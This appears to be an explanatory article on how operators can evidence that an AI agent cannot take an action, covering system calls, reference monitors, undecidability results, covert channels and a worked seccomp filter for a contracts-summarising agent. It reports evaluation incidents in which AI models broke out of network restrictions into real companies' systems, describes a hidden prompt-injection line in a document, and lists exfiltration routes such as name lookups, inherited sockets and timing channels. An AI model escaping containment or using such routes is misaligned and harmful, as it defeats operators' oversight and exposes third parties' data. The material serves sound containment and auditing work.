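# Technical evidence that an AI agent cannot perform a given action

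## What it means for an AI agent to be unable to act

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to read files, run programs or send messages. The companies that run agents (their operators) often want to tell customers, auditors or regulators that an agent cannot do a certain thing, such as open a network connection. "Cannot" may mean that the computer would block the action whatever the model produced, or only that the operator has instructed the model not to take it. Operating systems have been able to block actions for decades, because they have always had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. Together with the hardware they run on, they can also provide evidence that a restriction is in place. The value of that evidence depends on what "cannot" means and on how an agent acts.

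The example throughout is a firm that keeps its contracts in one folder on a Linux server. An agent reads the files and writes a summary of each. Some files are in awkward formats, so the agent can also run short programs that the model writes. The operator says that the agent cannot send the contracts anywhere.

### From text to action

A language model produces only text. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, according to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. That other code is usually part of a harness, the software around the model. According to *SkVM* (2026), a paper on making the same skills work across different agents, a harness manages the connection to the model, registers the available tools, dispatches the tool calls and controls how much of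 the conversation the model sees.

Suppose the agent has to summarise a scanned contract. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance "run Python" and ten lines of code that extract the text. The harness runs the code and sends the output back to the model in a new message. This repeats until the model replies with a summary instead of a tool call. If the model had written code to upload the contract, a simple harness would have run that too.

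Once started, the ten-line program is a process, which is a running program that the operating system keeps separate from others. The harness is also a process. Keeping the two apart helps because the harness runs code the operator chose, while the ten-line program's process, called the tool process, runs code the model chose.

A process can calculate on its own, but to reach the disk or the network it has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. It does this with a system call, which is a request to the kernel to, for example, open a file or create a network connection. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page calls this "the fundamental interface" between an application and the kernel. To upload a contract, the tool process would open and read the file, create a socket (an endpoint for network traffic), connect it to a remote machine and write the data into it, with at least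 one system call for each step. Programmers rarely write these calls themselves, because library functions make the calls for them. But a program can also call the kernel directly, so it can easily bypass a check in the library but not one in the kernel.

When the kernel opens a file, it gives the process a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file in later system calls. Sockets have descriptors too. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)* page, a descriptor by default stays open when a process goes on to run a different program, and one process can pass a descriptor to another. A tool process that cannot open a new connection may therefore still hold one that the harness opened earlier.

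Root is the administrator account, with user ID 0, and its processes bypass all the kernel's permission checks, as the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page explains. A tool process with full root powers could undo many of an operator's restrictions. Linux can also split root's powers into units called "capabilities" and grant only some of them. This use of the word is unrelated to how capable a model is. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a separate view of files, network and other processes. It can look like a separate computer from the inside, but its processes normally make their system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Whether they can reach the internet depends on how the container is configured.

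The operator's claim is too broad if the model runs on a provider's servers, because the harness has to send the model the text of each contract, so the contracts leave the firm's machine during normal use. Some tools also run elsewhere. Anthropic executes web search, web fetching and one kind of code execution on its own servers when an operator enables them, and the operator's kernel settings don't affect what happens there. The operator can at most defend the narrower claim that the tool process cannot send the contracts anywhere and that the harness sends them only to the model's provider.

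### Three meanings of "cannot"

People use the word for at least three different situations.

In the weakest case, training or instructions steer the model away from the action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and can install extra skills. The written guidance that such agents load at the start influences the model's output but enforces nothing, and later text can override it. All four agents also put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. In the contracts example, a contract might contain a line, perhaps in white type, that tells any AI system reading it to upload the folder. The model would then receive both that instruction and the operator's, and whether it uploads the folder would depend on which one it follows.

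Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, used cross-border trade documents to compare asking a model to protect data with enforcing that protection in software. When the prompt stated the duty to protect certain data fields, the fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases, compared with 0 of 105 when software at the tool boundary enforced the same duty. This is not very surprising, since a model can only obey an instruction about data after it has received the data. A proxy experiment that Lee and Lee cite is more relevant to operators because it counted actions. With only a prompt to restrain them, agents invoked unauthorised tools at rates of 48.5 to 68.5 per cent. An explicit list of allowed tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4 and 37 per cent, and filtering the tools out before the model saw them reduced it to zero. In Lee and Lee's test, however, enforcement protected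 only the fields named in the software's rules, and values outside those fields still got through in 7 of 7 cases.

"Cannot" may also mean that the model lacks the skill. This is the usual sense in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument", on which a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (2024) has a stricter standard, under which the system must be too weak to be dangerous even with every restriction removed. To show this, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone might use the system to do harm, designs simpler tasks that any such plan would require, and checks that the model fails at them even after being trained on them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*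 (2024) likewise defines inability as being unable to perform the action even when no human is trying to prevent it.

Arguments from lack of skill tend to stop holding as models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case that rests partly on the claim that the model does not combine top human-level stealth with basic awareness of its situation. The paper already expects to remove that argument from any future version. An argument from lack of skill was never available for the contracts, because uploading a file takes a line or two of code, and a model that can write a program to extract text from a scan can write that as well.

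The remaining sense is enforcement, in which the environment prevents the action. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the corresponding reasoning a "control argument", and its example starts from the premise that the system is capable of causing serious harm. The operator can accept the same premise about the contracts agent. It may have the skill to send the files, and a hostile document may have persuaded it to try, but the attempt should still fail. An inability claim in this sense states that named processes cannot perform a named action, during a stated period and under stated assumptions. Such a claim depends entirely on the restrictions, so despite the similar name it is close to the reverse of an inability argument, which should still hold without them.

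Even the people who run a system can easily mistake an instruction for enforcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real companies' systems. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". The new wording is clearly an instruction, and it replaces a claim about the environment that nobody had checked.

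### The reference monitor

An environment needs some mechanism to block an action. The classic account of the properties such a mechanism must have is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson was worried about malicious users who were allowed to write and run programs. An agent poses much the same problem, and Pirch and colleagues explicitly compare the model to the untrusted user.

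Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might try to reach, and each cell lists the permitted operations. In the contracts example, the row for the tool process would have "read" under the contracts folder, "write" under the summaries folder and an empty cell under the network.

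The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the check itself.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equated this with being capable of proof.

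These requirements are demanding. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, and it failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, even when working on a user's behalf. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken through it.

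The same test is useful for an agent. Suppose the operator has the harness search each of the model's programs for web addresses before running it. This check covers only the program's text, and a program can easily assemble an address from fragments while it runs. The tool process could also tamper with the check if it runs under the same user account as the harness and can overwrite the harness's files. Pirch and colleagues found this kind of weakness in all four of the agents they examined, where the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

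A check in the kernel does much better on the first two requirements. The tool process has to make system calls to reach the network, and without root powers or a flaw in the kernel it cannot change how the kernel handles them. The weak point is size, because a current Linux kernel is many times larger than GCOS III and nobody has analysed all of it. Operators therefore reduce the part of the kernel that a tool process can reach, for example with a seccomp filter, a small program in the kernel that restricts which system calls a process may make.

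The claim that an agent cannot perform an action holds only as long as everything the claim relies on works correctly, including parts that nobody thought of as security mechanisms. Lee and Lee recount an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access during an evaluation, but could use a local mirror of software packages. The agents got around the restriction by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the mirror and in another company's systems, and ended up inside that company's production infrastructure.

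### Why the evidence is lopsided

An inability claim covers every program that the model might write and every document that it might read, so one successful upload refutes it. A long period without a leak is only weak support. If the chance of a leak on any given day is *p*, and the days are independent, then the chance of seeing no leak in *n* days is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.3 per cent, a run of 1,000 days without a leak still happens about one time in twenty. Nearly three years without an incident therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, a system that leaks about once a year. This calculation is generous, because it assumes that future days will be like past ones, and a new model or one hostile contract breaks that assumption. If the agent never tried to send anything, the days without a leak are no evidence about the restriction.

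A lack of known incidents is also only as reliable as the search for them. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first review, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a separate batch that contained a break-in from January 2026. Deliberate attacks are more informative than waiting for incidents, but they have the same asymmetry. Anderson wrote that when the "tiger teams" hired by the military to break into its computers succeed, they reveal a flaw, but when they fail, the system's security remains "unknown".

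The solution is to argue about the mechanism, because nobody can list all the programs that a model might write. If every route from the tool process to the network passes through one check, and that check blocks every attempt, no such list is needed. Anderson's requirements therefore matter for evidence as well as for design, because they are the conditions under which examining one mechanism can show that no program the model writes will perform the action.

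The operator of the contracts agent can draw on five kinds of evidence. Configuration is the settings meant to cut the tool process off from the network. A test is a deliberate attempt to send something from inside the tool process, with a record of what happened. A proof shows mathematically that a mechanism's code meets its specification for every possible input, provided the proof's assumptions hold. A log records what the agent did or tried to do over a period. Attestation is a statement signed by the hardware about which software the machine loaded. It is meant for people who have no control over the machine and little reason to trust the operator's word.

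## Turning "the agent cannot do this" into a claim that can be checked

The sentence "the agent cannot send the contracts anywhere" doesn't specify which programs count as the agent, what counts as sending, or how long the restriction lasts. Two auditors could inspect the same server and disagree only because they made different assumptions about these points. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that the operator should specify all three before anyone looks at a record.

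### What a claim has to specify

Zhao calls a claim about an agent "auditable" when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to meet, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for getting from the records to a verdict

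The claim "our agent is safe" meets none of these requirements. More typically, a firm says "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of the approval policy. That version requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep a separate record. The rewritten claim is weaker than the original because it excludes emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once, but a customer can now see what the firm is promising.

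An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The records contradict the claim if they establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. They support it if they demonstrably captured every action in scope and each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. In Zhao's example, the gateway delivered an attachment to a press address, and the approval server's complete log holds no approval for it, so that one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. Zhao counts another email as undecidable because the firm lost the relevant hour of the approval log while moving its storage, and the approval may well have existed.

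Zhao's rule covers what an agent did, whereas an inability claim is about what it could have done. In the email example, the claim is undecidable from the agent's configuration, because a list of settings contains no emails. The settings are the central evidence for an inability claim, and a month without uploads is only weak support. If an administrator switches off all the network restrictions for an hour in March and the agent happens to send nothing, "the agent sent nothing in March" is still true, but "the agent could not send anything in March" is false, and a record of that hour contradicts it.

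An inability claim therefore needs three more entries. The first is a list of the processes it covers. For the contracts agent, these are the tool process and any process it starts, and the harness needs a separate statement. The second is the mechanism that enforces the limit, so that an auditor knows which settings to examine. The third is the trusted base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold.

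In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) honestly state the trusted base of a system they built to confine agents. They assume that the agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and will eventually turn malicious. They trust only the software and hardware that do the confining, which they assume have no vulnerabilities. They assume that the rest of the host machine is benign but can be compromised, and they do not trust the agent or any code it downloads or writes. They also concede that flawless software and hardware of this kind "does not exist in practice". An operator who lists the Linux kernel as trusted makes the same concession, and a customer can give the operator's claim less weight because of it.

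Zhao's worksheet for writing claims also has an "out of reach" field for what would remain unsettled even with every record present. In the email case, this would include what the approver understood, which no log can show. The field is worth filling in because, as *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out, people read status words too broadly and take "released" to mean "cleared for any use". "Cannot" is easy to misread in the same way.

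### Where the model runs

If the model runs on a provider's servers, "no network calls" can be true of every tool process even though the agent sends the contracts to the provider in its prompts. The operator can deal with this in two ways.

The firm could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own hardware. No part of the agent would then need an outside connection, and the claim could also cover the harness. Or the firm could keep the hosted model and name the provider in the claim as a permitted recipient. That is often the practical choice, but it weakens the claim more than it may seem to, because what the provider does with the prompts depends on its agreement with the firm, which no setting on the firm's server can enforce.

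A firewall rule that allows traffic to the provider's address does not distinguish the firm's account from anyone else's, so a program that could reach that address might be able to upload a contract to a stranger's account. If the provider's web-fetching tool is on, the model can also request a web address that contains part of a contract, and the provider's server would then send that text to whoever runs the site. The operator has to switch such tools off and include that setting in the policy.

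### Listing the routes

Next, the operator has to list every way the tool process could cause a contract to leave. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found all the ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". This matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because agents look for workarounds. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes measurements in which models found other unsafe paths after a safeguard blocked the direct one.

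A systematic way to start is to list the kinds of things a process can access. Lu and colleagues cover files, directories, processes, sockets and devices, and define reading and writing for each. For example, writing to a socket means sending data, and writing to another process means passing it a message.

The tool process could send data out by opening a new connection to a remote machine or, less obviously, by looking up a name. Before connecting to a site, a program normally asks a name server for the site's numerical address, and the name server passes the request on to a server that the site's owner controls. If the tool process looks up a made-up name that begins with a few words of a contract, whoever owns the rest of the name receives those words, even if the process never opens a connection.

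Blocking new connections doesn't stop the tool process from using one it inherited from the harness, which it can write to with the same system call it uses to write to a file. Linux also has several other calls that move data into a socket, and its io_uring interface lets a process queue requests for the kernel to carry out, including requests to open and use sockets. A rule that lists forbidden system calls has to account for all of these.

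The tool process can also start another program, such as a mail client or a file-transfer tool. Many restrictions on a process also apply to the programs it starts. They usually do not apply if the process uses the system's job scheduler to run a program later, because the scheduler starts that program, with either its own permissions or those of the user account.

That last case is an example of a wider problem, in which a program with more power acts on behalf of one with less. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could run the company's compiler and give it the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also kept a billing file, which it was allowed to write to and the users were not. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain that a user could give the billing file's name for the debugging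 output. The system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Every access check worked as designed, but the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and it used the company's to carry out the user's request.

A server has many possible deputies. The local name server, the print service, the mail system and the program that manages containers all accept requests from other processes, and many of them can reach the network. According to OpenAI (2026), the package mirror in the July 2026 incident was the only network access the models were allowed, and they used it to get out and into Hugging Face's systems. Permitted services therefore belong on the list of routes, along with whatever those services can reach.

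Files are a slower route. The tool process must be able to write summaries, and a more trusted program may later act on what it wrote. If the tool process can also write to a folder from which the harness loads code, code it puts there will run as part of the harness the next time the harness starts. If an ordinary backup job copies the summaries folder to a cloud service every night, the tool process can send a whole contract there by writing it into a "summary".

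The last route is through the people who read the summaries. An employee might forward a summary outside the firm, or follow an instruction in it to send the full contract to a given address for verification. An HTML summary can also link to an image on a remote site, with contract text in the image's address, and the reader's browser would send that text when it opened the file. No restriction on the tool process prevents any of this. The operator can prevent the image request by having summaries saved as plain text. For the other routes, the claim should state that it covers contract text only as far as the summaries folder.

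### Why no general test exists

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can determine from a server's configuration, for every possible system, whether the tool process could ever gain the right to send.

Their model takes a table of rights like Anderson's and adds commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, and if they are, it enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, the owner of a file might run a command that enters "read" in a colleague's row. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands puts that right into a cell that lacked it.

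The proof uses such a table to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a process in the table. The symbol in that cell becomes a right that the process holds over itself, and the process at the machine's current position also holds a right representing the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that swaps a few rights. The right representing the final state therefore appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no algorithm can decide for every table whether a right will leak. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable, but Zhao's verdict of the same name means that a record is missing, often one that someone could have kept.

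The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but an operator has only one system to check. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They gave two restricted cases. If no command can create new rows or columns, the question becomes decidable, although a general method may take impractically long. If every command makes only a single change to the table, there is a limit on the length of the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Harrison and colleagues described systems of this second kind as not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard the second case is and corrected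 it.

An owner can always give away rights to a file, so almost any useful system is unsafe by the paper's strict definition. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing "reliable" users and processes from the table before asking whether a system is safe. The trusted base serves the same purpose in an inability claim. The operator of the contracts agent claims only that the tool process could not get a network connection without help from somebody or something on the trusted list, such as an administrator.

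Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar result for agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Given some dangerous program, no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to it. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but it is still intractable in general. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to inspect the model's code and let only the harmless programs run. It matters much less to an operator who has closed every route to the network, because an upload program can then run but will fail to connect.

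A proof about one particular policy can also succeed. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that takes a policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state, and tries either to prove that the bad state is unreachable or to find a sequence of steps that leads to it. A language model writes the candidate proofs and counterexamples. The policy in the *Tether* experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, enough for a person to get something wrong, so an automatic search is useful even when it only finds mistakes. But the proof covers only the policy as written, so it cannot show that the server enforces the policy or that the policy's author thought of name lookups.

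### When the question can be answered

Jones, Lipton and Snyder, writing in the same year as Harrison and colleagues, described a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to its size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. The take-grant model, as it became known, represents processes and files as points in a diagram and rights as arrows between them. A process with the special right "take" over another can copy any right the other holds, and a process with the special right "grant" over another can give it any right of its own. Processes can also create new points and give up rights.

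The question is easy here because every take-grant system has the same rules for passing on rights, whereas Harrison and colleagues let the designer invent new commands. Rights spread only along take and grant arrows. If no chain of these arrows, followed in either direction, joins the tool process to any holder of the right to send, the tool process can never obtain that right, however many new files and processes anyone creates. On Linux, an operator can check whether one process can pass an open descriptor to another, which resembles a grant, and whether one has permission to control another with a debugger, which resembles a take.

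The fixed rules make the model less expressive, and few real systems fit it exactly. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, concludes that with some extensions it can still help find security flaws in existing systems. A more important limitation for the contracts agent is that the basic model, like that of Harrison and colleagues, covers only the acquisition of rights. Hardy's compiler wrote to the billing file for its users without ever giving them the right to do so. Similarly, a mail service could send the contract on behalf of a tool process that never gains the right to send. Later versions of the take-grant model added rules for the movement of information, and the operator's list of routes has to cover information as well as rights.

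### What a monitor can enforce

The operator also has to pick a policy that software can enforce while the agent runs. Schneider identified which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that monitors a program's steps and stops it when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a mechanism has information only about the program's steps so far, not about what the program will do later or might have done in other circumstances.

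The mechanism can therefore enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. A run of the program that breaks such a policy does so at a particular step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The tool process never opens a connection" is a safety property because opening a connection is a single step that violates it. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a monitor could never establish at any point in the run that the answer will not come.

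Information flow does not qualify either, although it is what the firm's customers care about. A message reveals something about a contract if the message would have been different had the contract been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, and a monitor observes only one. The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check. For example, if the tool process can send nothing at all, it cannot send the contracts. But this rule also blocks harmless traffic, such as downloading a software library.

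Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is close to the contracts case. It forbids sending a message after reading a file, and the monitor needs only two states. The monitor starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to "file read", where it blocks all sending. Lu and colleagues use the same idea for agents. They treat an agent that is allowed to both read a sensitive file and write to an outgoing socket as one that has already leaked the file. To avoid banning either action outright, they allow sending until the agent has read something sensitive.

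A fixed list of permitted actions cannot express a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose reading and sending are each allowed, but sending after reading is not. A checker that uses only the current action and a fixed list receives the same input for "send" whether or not the agent has read anything. If it allows the send, it also allows the forbidden sequence, and if it refuses, it also blocks harmless sends. The checker therefore has to keep some record of earlier actions. For the contracts agent, it is simpler to forbid sending altogether, because the tool process only needs to read contracts.

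Policies about meaning are harder to enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to software that inspects an agent's tool calls before they run. Such software can reliably enforce "after the user withdraws permission, send nothing", but not "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", because something has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and that judgment is sometimes wrong. For the same reason, no monitor can exactly enforce "the agent cannot disclose confidential information". An operator who wants to say "cannot" should therefore word the claim in terms of connections, files and processes.

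Schneider showed that when several monitors of this kind watch one process, together they enforce all of their policies, so the operator can safely add a second mechanism to a first. But Franco and Gershenson found that agents that are each provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. Suppose the firm runs a second agent on the same server, and this agent can send email but cannot open the contracts folder. If both agents can use the summaries folder, the first can copy a contract into it and the second can email that contract, even though each agent obeys its own rule. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) makes a related point about approving an agent's actions one at a time. A claim about one agent should therefore list any folder or service that the agent shares with other agents.

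### Covert channels

Even a complete list of intended routes would miss some leaks, because a program can signal through things that nobody designed for communication. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The firm is in much the same position with the programs that its model writes.

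Some of Lampson's examples are ordinary, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. In a stranger example, the system refuses to open a file for one program while another is using it. A program can then send data by opening and closing a file in a pattern, which a second program reads by trying to open the same file. This works even if the first program is only allowed to read files. A program can also send data by alternating between heavy calculation and waiting for the disk, while another program measures how fast the machine is running. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for transferring information.

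Lampson's rule for containing leaks was that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. This covers the tool process's helper programs, and it explains why the kernel and every permitted service end up in the trusted base. But trusting them is not enough to close the covert channels, because according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, these channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Lampson also did not expect any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

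Monitoring is little help, because a monitor cannot prevent everything it can see. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a mechanism can stop from those it can only observe. A mechanism can only observe the passing of time, so a monitor can end a program but cannot stop the clock that another process uses to time that program.

Lampson proposed making a program's visible behaviour follow a pattern fixed in advance, for example by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity. This can use a lot of computing resources, and limiting how fast the covert channel can carry data uses fewer. At one bit per second, a page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each takes a little under seven hours to send, and a password of 16 characters takes about two minutes. A low limit may therefore protect a folder of long contracts reasonably well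 without protecting the passwords on the same server. Covert channels also need a receiver, so the firm can reduce the risk by running nothing else on the machine. Lu and colleagues exclude attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit side effects of how processors work. The operator of the contracts agent should state a similar exclusion in the claim.

### The claim for the contracts agent

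The firm decides to keep its hosted model and to limit the claim to one month. Before the month begins, it fills in the following worksheet, which is Zhao's with the entries for inability added.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original statement | "The agent cannot send the contracts anywhere." |
| Claim | From 1 to 31 January 2027, no tool process of the contracts agent could pass data to another machine, or to any other process on the server, except by returning output to the harness or writing to the summaries folder. In the same period, the harness could connect only to the model provider. |
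| Policy and version | Contracts policy, version 2. Tool processes have no network access, may read the contracts folder and may write only to the summaries folder. No program runs files from the summaries folder or copies them off the server automatically. The provider's web tools are off. |
| Processes covered | Every process that runs code chosen by the model, and every process that one of these starts, directly or through another program. The second sentence of the claim covers the harness. |
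| Enforcement | A seccomp filter that refuses to create sockets; a sandbox with no outside network and a restricted view of files, processes and devices; a harness that closes its other descriptors before it starts a tool process; a firewall outside the server that passes traffic only to the provider. |
| Trusted base | The processor and its firmware, the Linux kernel, the harness, the program that sets up the sandbox, the firewall, and everyone with root access. |
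| Routes to close | New sockets, name lookups, inherited connections, other system calls with the same effect, helper programs, scheduled jobs, local services, shared folders, devices, and files that trusted programs later run. |
| Records and writers | The policy file and its history (operations team); the restrictions in force on each tool process (the program that sets up the sandbox); attempts to send data from inside the sandbox (a tester from outside the operations team); connections leaving the server (the firewall, which a separate network team runs). |
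| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records show that a covered process had an open route at any time in the month, whether or not it used the route. Supported if they show that every listed route was closed for the whole month and the tester found no other. Otherwise undecidable, with the missing record named. |
| Out of reach | Covert channels such as timing and system load; unknown flaws in the trusted base; what the provider does with the prompts; what people do with the summaries. |

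The entry on records has four different writers because records that only the audited party writes can never support a claim of this kind, as Zhao proves.

Suppose that on 12 January a faulty update left the tool processes running without their seccomp filter for 40 minutes. Under the decision rule, the claim still holds if the sandbox was working and had closed every route that the filter would have closed, because a new socket would have had nowhere to connect. If the sandbox was also missing, the claim is false for the month, even if the firewall recorded no unusual traffic. If nobody recorded whether the sandbox was there, the verdict is undecidable.

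## Blocking system calls with a seccomp filter

The contracts worksheet's first means of enforcement is a seccomp filter that blocks socket creation. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is the part of the Linux kernel that limits which system calls a process may make. It dates from 2005, according to Kerrisk's *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (2015), a talk by the maintainer of the Linux manual pages. The original version had only one setting, now called strict mode, which let a process read and write files it already had open, return from a signal handler (code that responds to an interruption) and exit. If the process made any other system call, the kernel killed it.

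Strict mode suits a program that only calculates, but it won't work for the contracts agent, because a Python program has to open the contract and many library files before it can extract any text. In 2012, Linux 3.5 added filter mode, in which a process supplies a small program that determines which calls the kernel will carry out. These programs use the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which dates from 1992 and originally selected network packets for a monitoring tool. By 2015, the Chrome browser, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the container software Docker all used seccomp filters.

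### What the filter sees and returns

Once a process has a filter, the kernel runs it at every system call, before carrying out the call. The filter receives 64 bytes of information, which the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* page lists:

- the number of the system call
- a code for the processor architecture
- the address of the program instruction that made the call
- up to six arguments of the call, as they stand in the processor's registers

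The filter cannot read file names or the text of messages, and it keeps no record of earlier calls. It therefore cannot enforce Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file.

A filter can load one of these values, do arithmetic on it, compare it with a constant, jump forward and return a verdict. Since it cannot jump backwards, it cannot loop, so every filter finishes. Before accepting a filter, the kernel checks that it has at most 4,096 instructions and that it ends by returning a verdict. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the possible verdicts have this order of precedence:

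1. Kill the process.
2. Kill only the thread that made the call. (Threads are parts of a process that run at the same time and share its memory.)
3. Skip the call and send the process a signal, which it can handle.
4. Skip the call and return an error code that the filter chooses.
5. Suspend the call and refer it to a supervisor, which is another process.
6. Refer the call to a debugger attached to the process. If there is none, the call fails.
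7. Carry out the call and log it.
8. Carry out the call.

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them at each call and takes the highest-precedence action that any of them returns. If one filter returns an error for a call and another allows it, the process gets the error.

### Putting a process under a filter

A process installs a seccomp filter on itself. For the contracts agent, the harness starts a child process, which installs the filter before it loads Python and runs the model's code. If the model's code ran before the filter was installed, it could open a connection.

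Before it can install a filter, a process must either hold a powerful administrator's capability or set an attribute called no_new_privs, which permanently prevents it from gaining privileges. This rule is needed because some Linux programs, such as sudo, run with root's powers no matter who starts them. Many of these programs do a little work as root and then call setuid to drop those powers. Without the rule, an attacker with an ordinary account could install a filter that skips every setuid call and returns error code 0, which means success, and then start one of these programs. The setuid call would appear to succeed, and the program would go on handling the attacker's input as root.

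When no_new_privs is set, the kernel starts programs that normally gain extra privileges, such as sudo, with only the caller's privileges, so a tool process cannot use sudo to become root. Child processes inherit the attribute, and no process can unset it. A harness that runs as root can install filters without setting the attribute, but the operator should set it anyway.

Child processes inherit filters, which stay in force when a process runs a different program. Filters do not cover jobs that the system's scheduler runs later. By default, a new filter covers only the thread that installs it, which can leave other threads unfiltered. Installing the filter in a new child process before it starts other threads avoids this problem.

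No process can remove its own filters, although it can add more if the existing ones permit the necessary call. This is safe for the operator because refusals take precedence over permissions. If the tool process adds a filter that allows everything, the kernel still applies the refusals in the old one. However, a process with full root powers can suspend another process's filters through the kernel's debugging interface, which is one reason everyone with root access is in the trusted base.

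### A filter for the contracts agent

On 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most servers, creating a socket is system call 41 and connecting it to an address is call 42. The filter below blocks both. It is modeled on an example in the Linux man-pages.

| Step | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the architecture code. | |
| 2 | If it is not 0xC000003E, go to step 9. | This is the code for 64-bit x86. |
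| 3 | Load the system call number. | |
| 4 | If it is greater than 1,073,741,823, go to step 9. | Some programs can use a second set of numbers, which starts above this value. |
| 5 | If it is 41, go to step 8. | Creating a socket |
| 6 | If it is 42, go to step 8. | Connecting a socket |
| 7 | Return "carry out the call". | |
| 8 | Return the error "operation not permitted". | |
| 9 | Return "kill the process". | |

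Suppose the model's program tries to open a contract. Python's request reaches the kernel as call 257, which opens a file. The architecture code matches at step 2, and 257 is below the limit at step 4. The call is neither 41 nor 42, so the filter reaches step 7 and allows it. The kernel then runs its usual permission checks on the file, which may still stop the process from reading the contract.

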